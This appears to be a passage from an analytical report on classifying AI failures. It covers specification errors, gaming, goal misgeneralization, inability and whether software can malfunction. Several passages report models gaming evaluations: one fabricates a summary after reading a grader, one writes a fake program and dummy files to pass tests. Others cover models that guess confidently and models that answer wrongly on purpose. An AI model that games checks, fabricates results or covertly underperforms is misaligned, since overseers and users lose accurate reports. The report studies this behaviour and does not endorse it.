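Kenton and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecification: misspecified data, a misspecified training process, and a failure to specify what the system should do in conditions unlike its training. They class the offensive output of language models under data. Their main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained largely on text from the web. OpenAI filtered this text by keeping pages that resembled a curated collection, but there is evidence that the collection was biased too. Kenton and colleagues also expected later models to train on text written by earlier ones, which would make the models more confident in their own output.

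The training process can be wrong even if the data are right. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. People sometimes interrupt the program while it is learning, and the designers want it to disregard the interruptions. A standard algorithm called Q-learning eventually does so, but another, SARSA, does not. A designer who picked SARSA would get unwanted behaviour from a correct reward. The decision to train the companion chatbot every night is the same kind of choice. A user whom the chatbot insults may insult it back, and that night the user's reply becomes training data. If the company had trained the chatbot only once, the chatbot's replies could not have affected what it learned.

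As an example of unfamiliar conditions, Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it answered as if the question made sense. A group of trolls might be just as unfamiliar to a chatbot trained on friendly conversation.

Under this scheme, the companion chatbot's problem is mainly that its data was misspecified. "Predict what a user would say" is a reasonable objective if the users in the data talk the way the company wants its chatbot to talk. The company's mistake was to apply that objective to every user's messages.

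### Whether copying is a kind of gaming

Mirroring can look like what alignment researchers call specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. For a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a reward, the flipped block is evidence that it can.

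The companion chatbot seems to fit the definition. It meets its objective perfectly, but the company doesn't get the friendly companion it intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for "reward hacking", which is another name for much the same thing. An objective is hackable if some change in behaviour scores better on it and worse on the true aim. The chatbot's objective is hackable because raising its rate of abuse from 0.1% to 1% improves its prediction penalty from 0.070 to 0.056 but makes it a less friendly companion.

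But Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, every imperfect reward is hackable by this test if a system may behave in any way at all, including at random. Their proof concerns rewards that add up over a system's actions, so it doesn't carry over directly to prediction, but it suggests that passing the test does little to distinguish the chatbot from other systems.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition of reward hacking that leads to the opposite conclusion. The definition takes ordinary behaviour as a baseline, on which the objective and the true aim are correlated, and counts optimising the objective as reward hacking only if the result serves the true aim less well than the baseline did. If the baseline is the users' own conversation, an exact copy is no worse, so no hacking has occurred. The answer depends on the baseline,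 however. If the company had released a chatbot with a 0.1% rate of abuse and the nightly training had raised it to 1%, the chatbot would have become worse than it was at the start.

Ordinary usage may help more than either definition, because people who speak of gaming usually have a loophole in mind. Krakovna and colleagues compare it to a student who is rewarded for correct homework and copies someone else's answers, avoiding the learning that the teacher set the homework for. The company asked for a program that would produce what users say, so when the companion chatbot copies them, it is doing its assigned task.

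A defender of the wider usage can reply that the robot arm wasn't looking for a loophole either. Training tried many movements and reinforced the ones that earned reward, much as training adjusted the chatbot's parameters. This is true, but the two cases differ in practice as learning improves. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer algorithm would miss, so gaming can get worse. A better learner in the chatbot's position gets closer to 1% and stays there. It therefore seems clearer to call mirroring a specification failure and to keep "gaming" for systems that get their score in a way the designers did not have in mind. Kenton and colleagues similarly discuss offensive output in one section and gaming in another. Their example of gaming is a pair of negotiating programs that drifted into a language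 people couldn't understand, because the reward covered successful deals and not intelligible English.

Recent language models provide many real cases of specification gaming for comparison. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, the model must summarise an article, but the file is empty and the grading program checks only the answer's format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and made up a summary. Every leading model they tested sometimes gamed the specification in most of the eight tasks. Explicitly telling the models not to use the exploit reduced the rate for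 nearly all of them, but did not eliminate gaming.

They also compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others.

*SysAdmin* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had to compile SQLite, a database program. When it failed, it read the test file, wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers to the test's queries, and created dummy files to satisfy the remaining checks. It described this plan in its written reasoning.

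These models used information about how somebody would score them. The companion chatbot has no such information when it replies to a user, and it would reply the same way if nobody scored it. The results on reinforcement learning also suggest that gaming tends to come from training on rewards and mirroring from training on prediction, although the models did some gaming before reinforcement learning.

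### When the objective was right

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training of the leading models, so they could not say how much of this gaming came from exploits that the training had rewarded. The training may have rewarded only honest work and still produced models that chase a score. The main objection to the alignment theorists' case, which also comes from alignment research, is that a system can learn the wrong thing from a correct objective, so bad behaviour does not prove that the objective was bad.

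The standard demonstration is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles competently. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to the wrong goal. Somebody who saw only the test levels might well conclude, wrongly, that the designers had rewarded running to the right.

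*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a program that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it was not told. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each incorrect one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the program learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The program followed that partner too, kept losing reward, and did far worse than a program that moved at random. The program that followed its partner received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

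This program mirrored its environment, with bad results, although its designers had never rewarded it for following anybody. They had given it a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. If mirroring can arise in this way, a chatbot's abuse is not enough to show that its objective rewarded abuse.

The objection doesn't affect the companion chatbot as described so far, because the calculation shows that the objective rewards a 1% rate under the conditions in which the chatbot works. It would apply if the company trained only on conversations in which both sides are polite. A program that had learned "be polite" and one that had learned "match the other person's tone" would predict these conversations equally well. With rude users, the first would stay friendly and the second would insult them, even though the objective didn't reward the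 second more than the first.

Defenders of the specification view can answer that the data were incomplete. Langosco and colleagues found that the program got much better at going for the coin when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward. If the training levels are part of the design specification, as training data are under this report's definition, the original specification was faulty and the researchers corrected it. Kenton and colleagues would probably agree, given how broadly they use "misspecification". *Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes specification gaming, in which the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen in the same system. The disagreement is therefore about whether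 incomplete data make a specification wrong or only insufficient. If they only make it insufficient, the chatbot trained on polite conversations is a counterexample to the specification view.

### Whether the label can fit anything

Another objection is that if incomplete data counts as a wrong specification, the diagnosis fits every bad outcome and no longer helps an engineer find the cause. Some other objective, dataset or filter would have prevented any given outcome, so a critic can always say afterwards that the specification should have included it. Even the poisoned warfarin model could count as a specification failure, because its designers had not specified a check for malicious records.

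Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell a welcome unexpected solution from an unwelcome one. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, once played a move that astonished expert players and proved pivotal in the game. Like the flipped Lego block, the move was an unexpected way of satisfying the objective. People admire the move and reject the flipped block because they know what they wanted. If they work out what they wanted only after seeing the result, calling it a "specification failure" means little more than that they are disappointed.

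Designers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what behaviour is acceptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a test of this kind. Designers list the behaviours they would accept, then find the ones that score best on the criterion they specified. If any of the best-scoring behaviours is not on the list, the criterion may be defective. The test concerns only the criterion, so designers can apply it before the system has done anything. If the company decides that it can accept at most one abusive reply in a thousand, but the best-scoring chatbot gives one in a hundred, the objective fails the test. The company could have found this out before launch by counting the abusive messages in its data.

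A failed test does not prove that the objective caused a particular incident, because a trained system may not behave in the way that scores best. Investigators still have to find out whether specification, learning or execution was at fault. For a chatbot that may send at most 0.1% abuse, three measurements would do most of the work:

| Abuse in the training messages | Probability of abuse that the model learned | Abuse in the replies sent | Source of the failure |
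|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | Specification |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | Learning |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | Execution, such as a fault in the code that picks replies |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Specification and learning |

These three figures make it possible to test whether a failure was a specification failure, but nobody outside Microsoft has any of them for Tay.

In CoinRun, the test is not decisive because its result depends on which environment it assumes. In the training levels, running to the right and going for the coin score equally well, so one of the best-scoring ways of playing is unacceptable and the test finds a possible defect. In levels with the coin somewhere else, only going for the coin scores best, and the test finds no defect. This problem does not arise for the company's companion chatbot, because the best predictor of any set of messages is as abusive as the messages are. Its objective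 therefore fails the test wherever more than one message in a thousand is abusive.

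## Telling what a system cannot do from what it was not trained to do

When a chatbot insults its users, the insults alone don't show whether it is incapable of politeness or just wasn't trained to be polite. The difference matters because most people take "technical failure" to mean that a machine can't do its job. It also affects the repair, because better learning may fix an inability but won't fix behaviour that the training rewards. Researchers test for the difference mainly by giving the system different prompts and comparing the results, so outsiders can run much of the test too.

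### Codex and the buggy examples

Codex is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether mistakes in the preceding code would lead Codex to write worse code than it was able to.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" calls a model misaligned with a user's intent if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can give the preferred output and can distinguish the situations in which the user wants each. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is "just incompetent".

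A model counts as capable of something it does not do by default if somebody can bring the ability out with a better prompt, with further training on far less data than the original training used, or by altering the model's internals. It also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires the ability. This definition does not require saying what a program intends, which, as Kenton and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to express mathematically.

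Chen and colleagues took 158 short programming problems, each with a description and tests for checking solutions. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex each problem on its own, after three other problems with correct solutions, and after three other problems with buggy solutions. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

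Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code narrowed the gap only slightly, and the gap was wider in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples, but that the buggy examples reduced their accuracy more. It suggests that buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts bugs may be imitating the data better.

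Chen and colleagues' argument has two weak points. First, they inferred from the clean prompts that Codex could write better code, but they only assumed that it could tell when a user wanted better code, because they thought a little more training would surely teach it to recognise the instruction. Second, the buggy examples may have confused Codex because they were unfamiliar, which would be an inability. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bugs.

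A later experiment is more ambiguous. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that four models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of one set of problems when they had to complete sound code, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when the code contained a potential bug. The drop is far larger than in the Codex experiment, but the bug was in the program that the model had to finish. The models may have missed the bug, or noticed it and been unable to work around it, and either would be a lack of ability. Codex only had to ignore mistakes in other programs, so the earlier experiment better separates imitation from lack of ability.

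*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns the same idea into a general method for diagnosing models. It measures how well a model performs a task when given correct answers to the preliminary steps, wrong answers, or no answers. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether the model performs worse with wrong answers than with none.

If a model fails Chen and colleagues' test, inability is ruled out as the explanation for its behaviour, but the specification may still have been correct. Codex probably was wrongly specified, because its data and objective rewarded buggy continuations. The program that ran past the coin in CoinRun also had the skill to reach it, but its reward was correct. Inability, in turn, is not always a technical failure. A chatbot can't speak Filipino if its designers gave it only English text.

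### Falsehoods copied from people

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made a similar distinction for false statements in *TruthfulQA*. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write this, so training a model to predict human text rewards it. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training data.

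TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" would pass. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a 250-question sample truthfully. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

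Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question by saying that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but useless.

A simple model explains why a fault that grows with learning points to the objective or the data. Suppose that a program reproduces people's answers with probability *s*, which rises as it learns, and otherwise gives the kind of answer an untrained program would give. If a share *m* of people's answers are false, and a share *g* of untrained answers are false, the program's rate of falsehood is

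*f* = *sm* + (1 − *s*)*g* = *g* + *s*(*m* − *g*).

Better learning increases *f* only if *m* is greater than *g*, that is, if copying people produces more errors than knowing nothing. For multiplication, *m* might be 0.02 and *g* 0.99, so learning reduces the error rate from 99% towards 2%. For the mirror question, *m* might be 0.6 and *g* only 0.2, because an ignorant program often says something harmless. Learning then raises the error rate from 20% towards 60%, as the program learns the superstition from people.

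A fault that shrinks with learning may still come from the objective. If training reduces the companion chatbot's abusive replies from 10% to 1%, the trend looks good, but the decline stops at 1% because the objective rewards that rate. The level where a fault settles is therefore better evidence of its cause than whether it is growing or shrinking.

The trend in TruthfulQA might also have come from how the questions were selected. Lin and colleagues tried many of their questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They added 380 untested questions. This selection could have favored questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong for some reason other than imitation, such as trouble with odd wording. But GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the selection, showed much the same trend. Larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues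 changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Lin and colleagues concede that these results do not rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning.

The trend has since ended. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's makers, the highest scorers are now often the most capable models. In *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) tested models on 790 of the questions, with two answers to choose from each time. GPT-5 chose the true answer 97.72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.85%. These scores are not comparable with the 58% from 2021, because guessing would get 50%. An older format with more options was even easier to guess. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on it without using the question. When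 models write their own answers, *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports 70% for a small version of DeepSeek R1, with another model as judge.

The improvement counts against the argument from growth, because it also seems to occur in models trained only to predict text. Better predictors may make more use of context, and so answer a question worded like a textbook's as a textbook would. If so, the share *m* depends on the prompt, and the 2021 trend is not a general law about prediction. The training objective still seems to matter, because at a given level of general ability, models trained only on prediction score well below those with further training. The benchmark's makers take this as evidence that the further training makes models more inclined to be truthful.

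### Rewarded guesses

A language model can also state something false that nobody ever wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to initial training on text and to how people grade models afterwards.

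Their argument about training assumes text without a single error. It turns the model into a judge, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The judge then faces a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from corrections that are usually small,

share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × share of the judge's mistakes.

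Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell a correct date it has never seen from an incorrect one. Because it makes mistakes when judging whether a date is correct, it must also make mistakes when generating one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after training on that text.

So hallucination can begin as a lack of ability. An exact copy of error-free text would contain no falsehoods, but learning to produce one would take an impractical amount of data. The mirror question is the opposite case, because a closer copy is more superstitious. The training objective also contributes to hallucination, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid every error but be terrible at predicting text.

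Grading then encourages the model to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday pays. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

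*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last three columns show their points per 100 questions under different deductions for a wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No deduction | Deduct 1 | Deduct 9 |
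|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −212 |

The model that made almost three times as many false statements is slightly better by the usual score. Other companies' models guessed too. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% of a cleaned-up set of these questions and got only 28.7% of those attempts right.

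The models were not necessarily trained to maximize these scores. OpenAI says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by motivating developers to build models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route. Developers often train a model on scores from a reward model, a program that has learned from human ratings. Raters often prefer confident answers, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. In that case, the fault is in the design specification. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models still hallucinate.

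Chen and colleagues' test can classify the invented birthday in two ways, depending on which better answer it is compared with. DeepSeek-V3 apparently lacked the ability to give the right date. But the prompt also allowed it to give no date, which only required recognising that it didn't know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. If DeepSeek-V3 could recognise its ignorance in this case, the wrong date shows both an inability and misalignment with the user's intent.

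### Tay and a chatbot of 2026

Tay could produce harmless replies, since it did so for hours. Outsiders don't know whether it could recognise abuse. If it couldn't, it lacked an ability it needed for friendly conversation on Twitter, and its tweets were incompetent in Chen and colleagues' sense. Its hand-written replies on sensitive subjects don't settle this, because a program can react to a name or a topic without telling a slur from a compliment. Nobody outside Microsoft can now test this by giving Tay a set of messages to sort.

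The test would be easy to run on a companion chatbot built on a current language model. Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 of its replies, of which 10 are abusive, and asks the same model to label each one. It correctly labels nine of the abusive replies and wrongly flags 20 of the civil ones. If the company had withheld every flagged reply, the rate of abuse would have fallen from 1% to about 0.1%, and users would have lost about 2% of the civil replies. An inability to recognise abuse can therefore explain at most one of the ten abusive replies.

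The same abusive sentence could therefore reflect an inability in a 2016 system and something else in a 2026 system, just as a doctor who overlooks a fracture on an X-ray makes a different kind of mistake from a passer-by who overlooks it.

Companies' published safety scores do not usually show whether a model could have recognised its bad replies, and finding out would take a separate test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, for example, gives the share of replies that avoided disallowed content in tests built around cases that earlier models had handled poorly.

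TruthfulQA comes closer to this kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues further trained a medium-sized GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer was true. It agreed with human judges 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. But the labelled answers included true and false answers to the benchmark's own questions, so the training may have taught GPT-3 the facts rather than brought out an existing ability to recognise many of its own falsehoods.

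### How hard to look for an ability

This difficulty affects every use of the test, because whether a system seems able depends on how hard somebody tries to make it succeed. A single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. *TriEval* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku got none of 30 TruthfulQA questions right because it wrote explanations instead of the single letter required. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failed question as an observation, and diagnoses a missing capability only after finding a consistent pattern across many similar questions.

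Whether a system can do a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues allowed 100 attempts and counted any success. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.005 probability of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, in 100 attempts, and over 99% in 1,000. Saying whether Codex can solve this problem therefore requires choosing how many attempts to allow and how likely success must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) fixes a computing budget and two cut-offs, a probability so small that success is practically impossible and a higher one that counts as reliable. For probabilities between the two, neither "can" nor "can't" seems right.

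An ability can also depend on the wording or language of the prompt. Nery and colleagues translated the TruthfulQA questions into Filipino, and DeepSeek V3's score fell from 84.68% to 57.22%, not far above guessing. GPT-5 scored the same in both languages. Since the facts were the same, DeepSeek V3 evidently had knowledge that it didn't use when asked in Filipino.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Chen and colleagues also count a little training as a way of bringing an ability out, which makes the boundary a matter of degree. Codex illustrates an ability that required training. GPT-3 solved none of the programming problems used to test Codex, and OpenAI trained the Codex models on 100 billion tokens of code. Starting from a pretrained language model made training faster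 but gave no better results than starting from scratch, which suggests that the code taught the skill.

It can also be misleading to infer that a model has an ability because another of its tasks requires it. The companion chatbot must pick up some of the signs of abuse to predict when users will be abusive. But this only shows that the model contains relevant information, and it may still be impossible to get the chatbot to label a message correctly.

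A claim that a system can't do something is therefore always provisional, because someone may later find a prompt that works. When judging a product, it is sensible to consider only what the company could reasonably have tried before release. If an afternoon of prompting would have shown that the chatbot could recognise its own insults, the company can't excuse them by saying that the system was unable to do so. That excuse is much stronger if it took a research team a year to bring the ability out.

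### When the user wants the abuse

Chen and colleagues' definition refers to what the user wants, which suits a programmer who wants working code. But the trolls who wrote to Tay wanted abuse, so Tay was not misaligned with their intent when it gave them abuse.

The definition has stranger consequences for the companion chatbot during the trolls' campaign, when 18.8% of its replies were abusive. Suppose that trolls receive 200 of every 1,000 replies and that every troll wants abuse. At that rate, about 38 of those 200 replies are abusive, which makes them successes by the user's standard. The other 162 are polite, and under the definition they are all misaligned if the chatbot could have recognised what the trolls wanted and provided it.

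Replacing the user with the company avoids this result, but Kenton and colleagues also list groups, countries and all of humanity as candidates. They distinguish what people instruct a system to do from what they would want if they were better informed. Companies' published rules of behaviour are one way to settle such conflicts in advance.

Even when a model is clearly able to do a task, whether it has failed depends on the standard used to judge it. In a case from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse the answer. The user wants the right answer, but other people may well be safer if the user doesn't get it. The wrong answer is misaligned by the user's standard, but it might be acceptable by a standard that puts the public first, unless that standard also requires honesty, in which case the model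 should have refused openly.

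## Whether a learned program has a specification it can violate

A chatbot has failed only if it fell short of a standard it could have met, and philosophers of computing disagree about whether programs have such standards. Some argue that ordinary software can never malfunction, because a copy of a program does exactly what its code makes it do. Others accept that ordinary software can be judged against a description of its function but think that a trained model has no such description. If either group is right, "technical failure" may be the wrong name for a chatbot's abusive messages.

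### From Turing's errors to a longer list

Turing (1950) divided machines' mistakes into errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion can occur only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that only types "0 = 1" may work exactly as designed and still make an error of conclusion each time.

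GPT-3's claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck was an error of conclusion, since the hardware worked and the sentence was false. An insult such as "nobody likes you" fits that category less well, because its main problem isn't that it is false. But it too is an error only because of what the words mean to people, so it is closer to an error of conclusion than to a hardware fault.

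*Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) gives a longer list. As *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2025) summarizes it, a computer system has five levels: the function people want from it, its design, its algorithms, its program code and the running hardware. Each level should carry out the one above. The examples here are for the invented companion chatbot.

| Error | How it arises | Example |
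|---|---|---|
| Mistake | People working at different levels misunderstand each other | The managers ask for a "lively" chatbot and the engineers think this includes insults |
| Failure | Somebody words a requirement wrongly or carries it out badly | The requirements say "reply as users do" when the managers want "reply as polite users do" |
| Slip | A programmer writes code that is badly formed or makes no sense | A bracket is missing |
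| Operational malfunction | Hardware fails while the program runs | A bad memory chip garbles a reply |

Operational malfunctions are the only errors that occur in the machine. People make the rest, and programming tools now catch most slips before the program runs.

*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) equates Turing's errors of conclusion with failures of design. This doesn't fit one of Turing's own examples, a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases. Turing wrote that we must expect such a method to go wrong occasionally. These errors can occur however well people design the machine, so they need not be failures of design. The distinction matters far more for a learning system than for a payroll program.

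### The argument that software cannot malfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) asks whether software can malfunction in the way physical products do. It distinguishes dysfunction from misfunction. A product dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect from products of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car when a normal one would. A cheap dart gun that often misses is working properly if other cheap dart guns miss as often.

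A product misfunctions if it can do its job but has an avoidable, undesirable side effect. One oven cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. A side effect is avoidable if comparable products don't have it and people can get those products without extraordinary effort. So a car that squeals misfunctions, but a petrol car that emits exhaust doesn't, although Floridi and colleagues allow that this judgement may change as cleaner cars become common.

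On one view, safety is a constraint on how a product performs its function, rather than part of the function. Defining an oven's function as cooking without damaging the house would make the scorched floor a dysfunction, but the argument is that nobody could finish such a definition, because it would have to exclude smoke, noise, bad smells and every other possible harm.

For software, they treat the compiled program as the type and each installed copy as an individual product. Every copy contains the same instructions, so unless the hardware is at fault, no copy can perform worse than the others, and therefore no copy can dysfunction. Suppose a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but typed a plus sign. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues judge each copy by the function its code actually has, which is addition, and conclude that the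 copy is working and the programmer made the error.

They argue similarly about side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare it with. They therefore trace the fault to the design and do not say that any copy misfunctioned.

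"On Malfunctioning Software" argues that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only in a loose sense. Its example is a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. The program misfunctions compared with a rival that does the same job without restarting or, if there is no rival, with a possible program that meets the same requirements. But the fault still comes from an error in the design or the specification, so the paper concludes that, strictly speaking, software cannot malfunction.

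Much of this follows from what the program is compared with. Copies of a program don't vary the way starter motors do, so comparing one copy with others is unlikely to reveal a faulty one. Engineers verify a program by comparing it with its requirements, and the program that adds fails that test immediately.

The conclusion also supports the specification view less than it might seem to, because Floridi and colleagues use "error of design" both for a wrong requirement and for a programmer typing the wrong symbol. If the design called for multiplication, the program that adds instead is a technical failure.

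Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. An AND gate outputs a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. If it ages so that one high input is enough, it has become an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned but denies that it computes wrongly, because it correctly follows the rule its new physical structure embodies. No machine could violate that standard, since the standard changes whenever the machine does. It may be the right standard for a theory of what computation is, but it can't help anyone decide whether a product is faulty.

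### The companion chatbot as a product

Suppose the company runs copies of its companion chatbot on many servers, all with the same parameters. The chatbot picks replies at random, so one user may get an insult and another may not, but the probability of an insult is the same on every server. No copy therefore dysfunctions under the definitions of Floridi and colleagues.

Whether the chatbot misfunctions as a type depends on its function. If its function is to chat, the insults are a side effect, and a rival chatbot that insults people only a tenth as often shows that most of them were avoidable. If its function is to talk as its users talk, a 1% rate of abuse is part of that function, and any chatbot with the same function must have it too. The definitions take the function as given and provide no way to choose between these descriptions.

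The argument from identical copies also has a problem when the copies keep learning. Suppose the company gives each customer a separate copy, which trains every night on that customer's messages. After a month, one copy is abusive in 5% of its replies and the rest in about 1%, although all the hardware is sound. If the parameters are data that the program works on, every copy still runs the same program, yet one is worse than the others at friendly conversation, which should be impossible if the argument is right.

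A defender could treat the parameters as part of the program, which would make each copy a different program with no identical copies to compare it with. This preserves the argument, but the defender must then refuse to compare products that the company sold under one name. The defender could instead say that every copy is equally good at learning from its customer, so none is worse than the rest. That reply assumes that learning from the customer is the program's function, which is the point in dispute.

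### Whether engineers control their programs

De Haas and Houkes (2025) claim in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument that software cannot malfunction rests on two assumptions. One, which they call self-containedness, is that a piece of software is a closed unit. The other, complete control, is that the engineer fully determines the machine's behaviour through that unit.

They deny that engineers have complete control over software, because it has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. They also deny that a program is a closed unit, because many people and processes now come between writing it and running it. They conclude that a digital product can perform badly without any hardware failure or design error. *Can't software malfunction?* (de Haas, 2025), a short summary of the paper, adds that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why it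 failed or who could have foreseen it.

The point about complexity seems weaker than the point about intermediaries. Engineers deserve less blame for a fault that nobody could have found, but it may still be a fault in their design. The point about intermediaries is more relevant to classifying a failure. A program depends on an operating system, libraries and online services that other people wrote and keep changing. Components that each meet their own requirements can still fail together.

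Buda and colleagues agree that the two assumptions are false but don't think that rejecting them is enough. On their reading, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the EVE Online incident on the engineers of Windows, who let the game interfere with a vital file. That would still be a design error, but in a different product. Floridi and colleagues argue similarly that if a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, mistranslates a correct program, the fault is in the compiler, which somebody also designed.

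A defender can repeat this for every component, but it becomes less convincing when each component met its requirements and nobody was in charge of the combination. If the defender insists that somebody should have designed the combination better, then "error of design" fits every bad outcome, which was also the danger with "specification failure".

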